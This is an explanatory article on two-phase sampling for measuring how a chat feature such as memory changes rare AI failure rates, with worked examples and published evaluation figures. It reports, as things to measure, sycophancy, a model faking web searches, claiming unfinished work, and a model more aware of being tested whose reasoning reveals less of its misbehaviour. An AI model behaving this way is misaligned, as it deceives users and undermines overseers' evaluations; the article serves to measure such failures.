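# Choosing which AI transcripts to grade: two-phase sampling for measuring how a feature changes the rate of rare failures

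## The problem, and the sampling designs borrowed from epidemiology

Companies that run AI chat systems change them often, for example by adding long-term memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, or by putting a new model behind the same interface. Some of these changes could make a harmful behaviour more common, and the company wants to know by how much. We call each change a *feature*, and the two sides of the comparison, with the feature on and with it off, the *arms*. The evidence is a large store of transcripts, the written records of conversations. A transcript is a *failure* if it meets a written definition of the unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's delusion or missing a plain threat of suicide.

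Software can sort the whole store of transcripts cheaply. A classifier, often itself a language model, gives each transcript a *score*, and any transcript that scores above a chosen threshold gets a *flag*. A flag is only a guess, so someone qualified has to read the transcript to find out whether a failure occurred. A team that can pay for two thousand readings cannot have all half a million transcripts read. Two-phase sampling is a statistical method for this situation. In phase one, investigators record something cheap to measure about every member of the population. They use those records to decide who gets the expensive measurement in phase two, and they write down each member's chance of selection so that they can correct for the unequal chances afterwards. Epidemiologists, who often study rare diseases with costly tests, have relied on such designs for decades.

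### Why reading at random fails

The simplest plan is to read transcripts at random from each arm and count the failures, but when failures are rare, this means reading many transcripts to find a few. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. A psychiatrist who read 10,000 random messages could expect to find one that suggested psychosis or mania and five that suggested suicidal thoughts. The shares are higher when counted by person. Of the users active in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. All these figures describe users in distress. Failures are rarer still, because the system answers some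 of those users acceptably.

OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations it picks because a model is likely to get them wrong. On hard mental-health conversations, experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Such tests compare models on difficult material but do not measure how often ordinary users encounter failures. OpenAI warned that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

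For production traffic, meaning real use, the company estimated that responses short of its standard had become 65% to 80% rarer, depending on the topic. That is an estimate of how a change altered the rate of a rare failure, and an outsider cannot judge it from the post, because OpenAI published no sampling design there: nothing on which messages it pulled for review, at what rates, or with what margin of error. (It did mention that clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.)

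OpenAI explained in a footnote why a flag alone does not establish that a conversation is unsafe. To catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, it has to tolerate some false positives. It compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

*Sensitivity*, which machine-learning engineers call recall, is the share of true failures that a classifier or a grader marks as failures. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-failures wrongly marked as failures, and *specificity* is one minus that rate. *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of flagged transcripts that are true failures. In a group of a million people, 100 of whom have OpenAI's one-in-10,000 disease, a test with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 99 of the sick. It also flags 1% of the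 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 of them. The positive predictive value is 99 out of 10,098, a little under 1%, so about 99 in every 100 people the test flags are healthy.

### Two-phase sampling

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory of two-phase sampling in 1938. Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox had asked him the question with a survey of American family spending in mind. Finding out what a family spent took a long interview by a trained enumerator, but asking about its income was quick. The surveyors therefore asked a large random sample about income, then interviewed a much smaller group, chosen by income, about spending.

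*Weighted Likelihood for Semiparametric Models and Two-phase Stratified Samples* (Breslow and Wellner, 2018) describes the general scheme. Investigators take a large random sample and measure a cheap variable that correlates with an expensive one. They divide the sample into *strata*, groups defined by the cheap variable, and randomly select people within each stratum for the expensive measurement. Because sampling rates can differ widely between strata, they weight each person by one divided by their *inclusion probability*, the known chance of being selected. If surveyors interview one rich family in ten and one poor family in a hundred, each rich family interviewed counts as ten and each poor family as a hundred.

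The weights work only if every subject's chance of selection is above zero and depends only on phase-one records. If a team reads only flagged transcripts, the unflagged ones have no chance of selection, and no weighting can recover the failures that the classifier missed. How much work the method saves depends on how closely the easy-to-measure variable tracks the hard-to-measure one.

### Case-control and case-cohort studies

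Epidemiologists also used deliberately unbalanced samples, in a design called the *case-control study*. Breslow's *Case-Control Studies* dates it back at least to 1843. Investigators take one sample of people with a disease, the cases, and a separate sample of people at risk who do not have it, the controls, and then compare the two groups' histories. In 1971 Herbst and colleagues used the design to study an outbreak of vaginal adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer, in young women. The mothers of seven of the eight cases had taken the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol (DES) while pregnant with them, but none of the 32 control mothers had used oestrogens in pregnancy. Forty families were enough to find this association, whereas a random sample of young women would have had to be enormous to contain even one case.

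The investigators set the disease rate in the sample by choosing how many daughters with and without cancer to include, so the rate of eight in forty doesn't estimate the rate in the population. The *risk ratio* (the rate of disease among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed) therefore can't be calculated directly from the sample. The *odds ratio* makes the same comparison using odds, an event's chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. Jerome Cornfield showed in 1951 that this selection doesn't change the odds ratio, because the odds ratio for exposure, comparing cases with controls, equals the odds ratio for disease, comparing exposed with unexposed. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is also close to the risk ratio, since the chance of staying healthy is near one in both groups.

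Doll and Hill's 1952 data on smoking and lung cancer, which Breslow reprints, provide a good example. Among men aged 45 to 64 in Greater London, 171 cases and 279 controls smoked 15 to 24 cigarettes a day, while 2 cases and 38 controls did not smoke. The odds ratio is (171/279) ÷ (2/38), about 11.6. Doll and Hill also knew from government records that London had 937,000 men of that age and that 1,474 of them died of lung cancer each year. They scaled the controls up to the population and the cases up to the deaths to get absolute rates of 1.67 deaths per 1,000 men a year for those smokers and 0.14 for non-smokers. A developer who samples from its own logs is better placed than they were, because it has the totals for every group it samples from.

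In a *case-cohort study*, the comparison group is instead a *subcohort*, a random sample of the whole cohort (the defined population that investigators already follow), drawn without regard to who falls ill. Prentice (1986), in *A Case-Cohort Design for Epidemiologic Cohort Studies and Disease Prevention Trials*, proposed collecting covariates, the facts about a person that might explain the outcome, only for the subcohort and the people who fall ill. EPIC-InterAct, a European project on type 2 diabetes, is a large example. *The EPIC-InterAct Study* reports 12,403 verified cases among 340,234 people in eight countries, and a subcohort of 16,154. Because the subcohort was drawn from the whole cohort, it included 778 of the cases, so the two groups contained 27,779 people in all. For *Differences in the prospective association between individual plasma phospholipid saturated fatty acids*, the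 researchers needed blood fatty acid measurements for only about 8% of the cohort.

The subcohort represents the entire population, including people who later become cases. So if investigators divide the number of cases by the number of subcohort members, separately for exposed and unexposed people, the ratio of the two results estimates the risk ratio, even when the disease is common. Breslow illustrates this with a vaccine trial. He adds that one subcohort can serve as the comparison group for several diseases, which would help a developer who wants to track several kinds of failure with one random sample of transcripts.

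White brought the two traditions together in 1982. *Optimal Designs of Two-Phase Case-Control Studies for General Predictor Effects* (2022) traces the design of two-phase studies to her paper. Its first stage recorded a rare disease and a rare exposure, and its second collected covariates on a subsample chosen according to both. Cain and Breslow (1988), in *Logistic Regression Analysis and Efficient Design for Two-Stage Studies*, extended her analysis and showed how much such a design can save. They used the records of 8,096 coronary bypass patients, 202 of whom died, to examine how far the severity of women's illness explained their higher death rate compared with men.

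Cain and Breslow treated the medical details as known for only 200 patients, roughly 100 who died and 100 who survived. Analyzing these 200 alone gave a standard error of 0.348 for the effect of sex, measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio. When they added the phase-one data, which recorded the sex and survival of all 8,096 patients, the standard error fell to 0.190. That is close to the 0.171 they got from full details on every patient, though it used the details of only about one patient in forty.

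### When the outcome is the expensive part

That result depends on the hospitals knowing who had died, which let Cain and Breslow select deaths from a complete list. *Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* (Wild, Andrieu and colleagues, 2008) makes this part of the definition. It describes phase one as a study "with known disease status and inexpensive covariate information", so the expensive measurement left for phase two is a covariate.

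With transcripts, by contrast, the developer's logs usually show the exposure, which is the arm a transcript belongs to, but experts have to read the transcript to determine the outcome. Nobody has a list of failures from which to draw cases. A "case" in the sampling plan is a transcript that the classifier flagged with a high score, and most of these may turn out to be harmless. The unflagged transcripts, which look like natural controls, include real failures that the classifier missed. If a team used flagged and unflagged transcripts as the cases and controls in the ordinary case-control calculation, it would estimate how the feature changes flagging, which can be very different from how it changes failure.

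This difference determines most of what a developer can borrow from epidemiology. The classical arrangement applies again later, once graders have confirmed a set of failures and somebody wants to know what caused them. The hardest thing to measure may then be a *costly covariate*, a fact about the transcript that only a reader can establish, such as whether the user had hinted at a crisis long before the failure.

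The closest precedent is chart review. Algorithms search hospitals' electronic records for patients who seem to have a given disease, but someone must read a patient's chart to find out whether they really have it. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) shows why reading random charts is a poor use of that person's time. If 2% of patients have the disease, 500 random charts contain about ten cases. If the algorithm found nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to 60%. Reviewers therefore tend to read flagged charts at a much higher rate than unflagged ones, but many then forget to correct for the unequal rates.

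In an example from Bhasin and colleagues, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers read 50 flagged charts and 50 unflagged charts, and find the disease in 49 of the flagged and 3 of the unflagged. From these raw counts, the algorithm appears to have caught 49 of 52 cases, a sensitivity of 94%. But the reviewers read half of the flagged charts and only one in twenty of the unflagged, so each case found in a flagged chart should count as 2 and each case found in an unflagged chart as 20. With these weights, the algorithm caught an estimated 98 of 158 cases, a sensitivity of 62%. The same weighting that corrects a sample of rich and poor families corrects this error, which is called *verification bias*.

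The example's estimate of 60 missed cases is also fragile, though Bhasin and colleagues do not dwell on this. It rests on three charts, and a fourth would have raised it to 80 and lowered the sensitivity to 55%. Failures in transcripts are far rarer than the disease was in that hospital, so estimates from transcripts are much more fragile.

Chart review can also be used to compare groups. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (Lumley and Chen, 2022) describes a study of 10,335 children in which Shepherd and colleagues audited 996 records by hand. The auditors checked the mother's weight gain in pregnancy, the length of the pregnancy and whether the child had asthma. Asthma was one of the study's outcomes, so this work is closer to transcript grading than most of the literature on health records, where audits more often check an exposure, as in *Two-phase analysis and study design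 for survival models with error-prone exposures* (Han, Lumley and colleagues, 2020).

Online platforms have recently built sampling systems designed for outcomes that are expensive to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes one that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Each day it draws a probability sample of views, weighted towards risky and widely seen items. A language model labels the sampled items, and the team validates those labels against a reference set. The system had run daily for over a year. It estimates how common violations are on a given day, but a developer with a new feature needs the ratio of two such rates. Both rates are tiny, and error in either one carries over into the ratio.

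### A running example

In this example, which uses invented but plausible figures, a developer has 500,000 transcripts from each arm. The arm with the feature off has 100 true failures, and the arm with it on has 200. The classifier has 80% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate in both arms, and the budget covers 2,000 expert gradings.

With the feature off, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 failures (80%) and about 2,500 of the 499,900 harmless transcripts (0.5%), for about 2,580 flags in total. With the feature on, it flags 160 of the 200 failures and 2,499 of the 499,800 harmless transcripts, for 2,659 flags.

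| Expected number | Feature off | Feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| True failures | 100 | 200 |
| Failure rate | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Flagged failures | 80 | 160 |
| Flagged non-failures | 2,500 | 2,499 |
| All flags | 2,580 | 2,659 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Failures without a flag | 20 | 40 |
| Transcripts without a flag | 497,420 | 497,341 |
| Failures in a random 1,000 transcripts | 0.2 | 0.4 |

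The true risk ratio is 2, and at these rates the odds ratio is 2.0004, so the choice between them hardly matters. The developer doesn't know either ratio. Before grading, it knows the number of transcripts and the number of flags.

Failures have doubled, but flags have risen by only 3%, because each arm also has about 2,500 false alarms. Even that 3% is hard to distinguish from chance, because the arms differ by about 80 flags and two counts of this size would typically differ by about 70 by chance alone. A small rise in the classifier's false positive rate could also add more flags than the feature's real effect does. If the feature made transcripts longer or more emotional, for example, and the rate rose from 0.50% to 0.52%, the on arm would gain another 100 false flags.

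The feature's effect shows up in the positive predictive value, which roughly doubles from 3.1% to 6.0% although the classifier is no better or worse. Positive predictive value rises with the rate of failure, which is why Bhasin and colleagues warn against one hospital using another's figure. For the same reason, experts have to read transcripts from both arms. A team that graded flags only from the off arm and applied its 3.1% to both would estimate 80 flagged failures without the feature and 82 with it, and would wrongly conclude that the feature was close to harmless.

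The developer would learn almost nothing by grading transcripts at random. If it uses its 2,000 gradings on 1,000 random transcripts per arm, it can expect 0.2 failures with the feature off and 0.4 with it on, and the graders have a 55% chance of finding no failures in either arm. To expect ten failures in the off arm, they would have to read 50,000 of its transcripts, which is 25 times the 2,000 the developer can have graded in total.

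Grading a random 1,000 flagged transcripts from each arm would be far more useful, with about 31 failures expected from the off arm and 60 from the on arm. The budget does not cover all 5,239 flagged transcripts, so the developer has to sample from these too. A fifth of the failures are also not flagged. With the feature off, the 497,420 unflagged transcripts contain 20 failures, so a grader reading them at random would read about 25,000 for each failure found.

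## Defining the comparison and assembling the cheap records

In the running example, the feature doubles the failure rate. That figure depends on choosing to divide one rate by the other and to count conversations. Counting users or replies instead can give a smaller increase, or none, from the same events.

### Choosing the rate and the unit

Suppose the feature is long-term memory, and each arm has 100,000 users who hold five conversations each. Memory makes conversations longer, raising the average number of replies per conversation from ten to twenty. Each failed conversation contains one bad reply. In the off arm, the 100 failures happen to 80 users. In the on arm, the 200 failures happen to 120 users, because the system sometimes remembers a user's false belief and agrees with it again the next day.

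| Rate per 100,000 | Feature off | Feature on | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies, per reply | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed conversations, per conversation | 20 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Users with at least one failure, per user | 80 | 120 | 1.5 | 40 |

All three rows are correct. The average reply is no worse than before, but each conversation has twice as many replies, any of which could go wrong. An engineer checking whether memory has degraded the model's answers could reasonably use the first row. That row would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the feature harms more people, because longer conversations are part of the feature's effect.

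The extra replies may also be riskier than the early ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, a model correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but may do worse many messages later.

OpenAI uses different units for different purposes. Its estimate of the share of weekly users showing possible psychosis or mania is seven times its estimate of the share of messages that do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the safety tests for one of its models. In the standard tests, OpenAI judges only the last reply in a conversation. In simulated long conversations about mental health, it judges every reply, which also catches a dangerous answer halfway through. Whatever the unit, graders need to see the whole conversation, because warning signs can be "spread across messages",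 as OpenAI puts it.

The number of users with at least one failure is hard to estimate from a sample of transcripts. If graders read one of a user's five conversations and find nothing wrong, they don't know whether the other four contain a failure. A developer who wants this number has to sample users and then search every conversation those users had. It is easier to estimate the total number of failures in each arm and divide by the number of users. In the example, this gives 100 and 200 failures per 100,000 users, a ratio of 2.

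A ratio also doesn't show how many people the feature affects. The risk ratio is 2 whether a failure rate rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 2%. The *risk difference*, the rate with the feature minus the rate without it, distinguishes these cases. In the last row of the table it is 40 per 100,000, so if a million people received the feature, about 400 more of them would experience a failure. Reporting both numbers makes sense.

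A developer has less reason to report an odds ratio, because it knows the size of every group it samples from. The odds ratio also differs substantially from the risk ratio when failures are common. Suppose the team looked only at conversations in which someone discloses suicidal intent. If the system failed in 20% of them without the feature and 40% with it, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 2.67.

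### Where the two arms come from

A randomised experiment (an A/B test) is the safest source. The developer assigns the feature at random, so any pre-existing differences between the users in each arm are due to chance. If the feature is memory, the developer should randomise users rather than conversations. Otherwise the same person would be in both arms, and a conversation with memory on could change how they behave in the next one with memory off.

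OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes early A/B tests in which the company measured sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) in a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model than with GPT-4o among free users (a risk ratio of 0.31) and 75% less common among paying users (0.25). OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so an outsider can't calculate the risk differences. Random sampling presumably worked because sycophancy is much more common than the failures in the running example.

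Randomising users doesn't automatically make their conversations comparable. Suppose memory brings people back for many small everyday questions, so that the on arm has 200 failures in a million conversations and the off arm has 100 in 500,000. The rate is 20 per 100,000 conversations in both arms, although the average user in the on arm experiences twice as many failures. Dividing failures by the number of users assigned to each arm avoids this problem, because the feature can't change that number.

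Adjusting for conversation length or topic can cause a similar problem. If memory leads people to confide more, and the system handles confidences badly, comparing only conversations on the same topic removes part of the effect the team wants to measure.

Many features reach users through a *staged rollout*, in which some countries or subscription plans get them weeks before others. If the developer randomizes the order, the rollout is still an experiment. Otherwise, the early groups may differ from the late ones, and a before-and-after comparison within one group includes the effects of anything else that changed in those weeks.

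Failure rates can change a lot without a new feature. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's lifetime than it changed between that model and the next, though for the categories with the largest swings, the change of model made the bigger difference. Some of the variation may come from OpenAI's edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Such edits during a feature's rollout would also make the feature's effect harder to isolate.

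The usual remedy is to subtract the change seen without the feature or, on a ratio scale, to divide by it. Suppose failures rise from 20 to 44 per 100,000 conversations in countries that get the feature, and from 30 to 33 over the same weeks in countries that don't have it yet. The first rate has risen 2.2-fold and the second 1.1-fold, so the estimated risk ratio is 2.2 ÷ 1.1, or 2. This method assumes that both groups of countries would have seen the same proportional change without the feature. It also requires a lot of grading, because graders have to estimate four rare rates instead of two.

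The weakest source is a log of users who chose the feature themselves. People who turn memory on may be heavier users or may use the system as a companion, and either could raise their failure rate even if memory does no harm. This is *confounding*, in which another factor affects both who has the feature and how often failures occur.

The bias from differences in usage can be large. In a hypothetical example, memory has no effect, and 100 in every 100,000 heavy users have a failure, against 10 in every 100,000 light users. If heavy users make up 10% of the group without memory and 50% of the group with it, the groups' failure rates are 19 and 55 per 100,000, so memory appears to almost triple the risk. To adjust for this, the developer compares the groups separately among heavy and light users, then averages the results using the same mix of heavy and light users for both groups. The ratio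 of the adjusted rates is 1.

The adjustment corrects only for differences the developer recorded. It should use records from before the user turned memory on, because heavy use afterwards may be a result of the feature. Earlier activity, language, subscription plan and past classifier scores are all easy to obtain, but learning of a recent bereavement requires someone to read the transcripts. Comparing each user with their own past removes lasting differences between people, though it doesn't help if a user turned memory on because their life had just got worse.

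### Replaying the same conversations

A developer can also create both arms itself. It takes real conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the system write the next reply twice, once with the feature and once without. Both arms have the same users and the same user messages, so a difference in the replies can't come from either.

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, is the fullest account of replay so far. Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast, before a new model's release, how it would behave. They drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For each forecast, they sampled users' messages uniformly from the previous model's traffic, kept the conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply.

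An automatic grader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions, then checked each new reply for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate. The other nine included lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the new replies.

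The main result covers the types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts got 7 right. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the one model for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, and the other nine are retrospective. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, replay was right in 8 of 14 cases, hardly better than chance, and the tests on difficult prompts were right in 9.

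Estimating a risk ratio also requires the size of the change, and the appendix's results on size are less encouraging. It lists simulated and real rates for each pair of models. In all eight cases where the real rate rose at least 1.5-fold, the simulated ratio was too small, and in one of them the simulation showed a fall. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, hateful content rose 2.2-fold in real traffic and 1.8-fold in simulation, while sexual content involving minors rose 1.7-fold in real traffic and less than 1.1-fold in simulation. Selecting the largest real increases exaggerates the shortfall, because chance will have inflated some of them, but a developer should still be cautious about treating a small simulated increase as reassuring.

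OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the forecasts of individual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, although they were more accurate for most of the categories whose rates changed a lot.

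The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, a 21-fold error. They had expected the rate to fall steeply from the previous model's 11.0, but it tripled.

To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own real traffic. This held the model and the conversations fixed, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, meaning the tools and software around the model. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The team calculated that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since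 corrected.

When a developer replays both arms through the same simulator, some of this error should cancel out of the ratio. It won't cancel if the feature depends on the part the simulator gets wrong. For example, to replay a conversation with memory on, the developer has to reconstruct what the system would have remembered about that user on that day.

Another miss is closer to what a memory feature might cause. Emotional reliance, the team's category for replies that encourage harmful dependency, rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the forecast was 10.6. Williams and colleagues don't discuss this miss separately. One possible reason for it is that the older model had shaped the replayed conversations up to the last reply, so they could not show a dependency that the new model built up over many exchanges. However, when the team simulated several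 turns in early experiments, it found no meaningful improvement.

Replay holds the length of the conversation fixed, so in the memory example it would estimate the first row of the table, a ratio of 1, and miss the doubling per conversation. It also has trouble measuring very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The example's off arm has one bad reply in 50,000, so 200,000 replayed replies would contain about four bad ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions oversample the riskier conversations and then correct for the oversampling, which is the idea behind two-phase sampling.

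The reliability of these rates depends on the automatic graders, and OpenAI discloses little about how it checked them against people. The appendices to the Deployment Simulation paper define the categories, log corrections to the forecasts and list the rates, but they don't compare the graders with human readers. Williams and colleagues say only that they reused graders OpenAI had validated for its system cards, citing the GPT-5 card.

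In that card, OpenAI reports that a monitor for deception had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal set of conversations. OpenAI doesn't say who labelled the conversations or what share were deceptive, and without that share we can't work out the monitor's precision on real traffic. People agreed with the verdicts of a different grader, which checks facts, 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to spot more errors than the people did.

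The agreement between forecast and real rates can't show whether the graders are accurate, because the same graders produced both rates. If a grader missed half the harmful replies in both the simulation and real traffic, the forecast would still look perfect.

OpenAI has since used replay to compare two models directly, which is closer to measuring a feature's effect. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol complete the final turn of each. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for severe misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a ratio of 0.47. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even with only 107 flags in total.

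But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, this difference could explain part of the improvement. When OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model showed such awareness, severe flags fell even more, by about 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can only exclude tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI found in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

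A replay may also cover only part of the product. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated from replay that about 47 per 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy. It expected a lower rate in real use, where other safeguards also operate, but Williams and colleagues measured 63 per 100,000 after release. A team should therefore decide whether it is comparing models or whole products, and should not assume it knows whether the rate in real use will be higher or lower than the rate in replay.

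The choice of conversations matters too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting failure rates loosely tracked real rates for ordinary chat, but tracked them much less well for failures tied to longer tasks with tools. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they could hardly reveal a failure that first appears at the fortieth message.

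So for a feature like memory, the better plan is to replay conversations before launch as an early warning, and to estimate the change in the failure rate with a randomised experiment on users.

### What phase one has to store

Phase one produces a table with one row per transcript. Each row should record the arm the developer assigned the user to and, separately, whether the feature did anything in that conversation. Some people with memory switched on will have nothing stored yet. Dropping them from the on arm alone would undo the randomisation, because the off arm contains similar people whom nobody can identify.

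The row also needs the transcript's date, length and topic, and what the developer knew about the user beforehand. Length and topic work well for deciding which transcripts to read, even though they are poor variables to adjust for, as explained above.

The table should record the classifier's exact score as well as its flag. With the flag alone, the off arm's unflagged transcripts all look alike, and graders can only read them at random. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged transcripts with scores closest to the threshold contain half of the 20 missed failures. Graders reading that group would find one failure per 1,000 transcripts, compared with one per 25,000 or so if they read at random. Scores also let the team move the threshold later without rerunning the classifier.

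The record of each score should include the version of the classifier that produced it, and the prompt if the classifier is a language model. OpenAI changed its graders after publishing the GPT-5 card, so Williams and colleagues had to use recalculated GPT-5 rates to compare that model with later ones. In a staged rollout, a classifier update could arrive in the same week as the feature, and the resulting change in scores could look like an effect of the feature. The simplest protection is to keep the transcripts long enough to score both arms again with a single version. Even a single version can make more mistakes in one arm than in the other, and detecting this requires graded transcripts.

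A user code shows the team which transcripts belong to the same person. In the on arm of the example, 200 failures come from only 120 people, so they carry less information than 200 unrelated failures would, and the margin of error must be wider. OpenAI stripped account-linked identifiers from its data before the Deployment Simulation work and published rates per reply. Replacing each account name with a random code would protect privacy in much the same way while still letting the team count by user.

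Some transcripts will have no score, perhaps because they were too long for the classifier or in a language it doesn't handle. The table should mark these scores as missing. If the software records them as zero instead, the longest conversations end up in the group that graders are least likely to read, and memory would put more of the on arm's transcripts in that group. Unscored transcripts should form their own stratum, with a nonzero chance of selection.

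Other transcripts never enter the table because they fall outside the *sampling frame*, the set of transcripts that could be selected. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained. If memory prompts people to use temporary chats for the subjects they least want remembered, the on arm will lose some of its most sensitive conversations, and the feature will look safer than it is. A developer can at least count the excluded conversations in each arm, often without opening them.

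## Selecting transcripts when the failure itself is what must be graded

Once the phase-one table is complete, the developer in the running example has to choose which 2,000 of the million transcripts experts will read, and the best choice depends on what it wants to estimate. The best sample for estimating the failure rate in one arm consists mostly of unflagged transcripts, while the best sample for estimating the ratio of failure rates between the arms may contain hardly any.

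### Dividing the gradings between strata

The developer sorts the transcripts into strata by arm and by score. It samples the arms separately so that it can compare them, and it uses the same score boundaries in both. In the simplest version, each arm has two strata, flagged and unflagged. Graders read a random sample from each stratum, and the developer scales up the number of failures they find. If they read 100 of the off arm's 2,580 flagged transcripts and confirm three failures, each failure counts as 25.8, which gives an estimate of about 77 failures among the flagged transcripts.

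Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of measurements among strata. Under *Neyman allocation*, each stratum gets gradings in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the stratum's transcripts that are failures. It is largest when half the transcripts are failures and zero when all or none are, because grading one transcript would then reveal the outcome for the whole stratum.

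To see why, let A be a stratum's size times its standard deviation, and let m be the number of transcripts graded in it. The variance of the estimated number of failures in that stratum is A²/m, ignoring a small correction for never grading the same transcript twice. One extra grading reduces this variance by about A²/m². If the reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the team could improve the estimate by moving a grading to the stratum with the larger reduction. At the best split, the reduction is therefore the same in every stratum, which means A/m is also the same and m is proportional to A. The total variance is then the square of the sum of the As, divided by the total number of gradings.

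| Feature off | Transcripts | Failures | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Share of gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,580 | 80 | 0.173 | 447 | 12% |
| Unflagged | 497,420 | 20 | 0.0063 | 3,154 | 88% |

So if the off arm gets 1,000 gradings, 876 of them go to transcripts that the classifier didn't flag. A flagged transcript is about 770 times as likely to be a failure as an unflagged one, but graders read flagged transcripts at only 27 times the rate. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which explains how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, derives nearly the same result for individual items. It shows that the chance of sampling a video should be proportional to the square root of its probability of breaking the rules. Under that rule, graders would read flagged transcripts at about 28 times the rate of unflagged ones, since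 the square root of 770 is about 28.

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the grading is meant to estimate. A team can start from a guess or estimate the rates as it grades, as in the chart reviews of *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025). A poor guess makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the team grades some transcripts from every stratum and computes the weights from the actual sampling rates.

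### Why missed failures limit the gain

With Neyman's split, the estimated number of failures in the off arm has a standard error of 114, compared with 224 for 1,000 transcripts chosen at random. The variance (the standard error squared) is 3.9 times smaller, so random selection would need about four times as many gradings to be as precise. But the standard error is still larger than the true number of failures, which is 100, so the estimate is useless.

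The failures that the classifier missed account for most of the remaining variance. When failures are rare, the variance from a random sample is roughly the number of transcripts times the number of failures, divided by the number of gradings. For a random sample of the whole arm, this is 500,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000, or 50,000. Even if the developer already knew exactly how many flagged transcripts were failures and could use all 1,000 gradings on the unflagged ones, the variance would still be 497,420 × 20 ÷ 1,000, or about 9,950.

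The second figure is about a fifth of the first because the classifier doesn't flag a fifth of the failures. Almost every transcript is unflagged, so the number of transcripts hardly changes between the two calculations, and the ratio is roughly one minus the sensitivity. The gain over random sampling therefore can't exceed about 1/(1 − sensitivity), which is 5 for this classifier. The next table shows the limit for other classifiers and the gain from Neyman allocation if the false positive rate stays at 0.5%.

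| Sensitivity | Limit on the gain | Gain achieved | Gradings spent on unflagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 93% |
| 80% | 5 | 3.9 | 88% |
| 90% | 10 | 6.8 | 82% |
| 95% | 20 | 11.7 | 76% |
| 99% | 100 | 34.6 | 59% |

Cutting false alarms helps much less than catching more failures. Reducing the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise the gain at 80% sensitivity only from 3.9 to 4.6. Halving the number of missed failures instead would raise it to 6.8.

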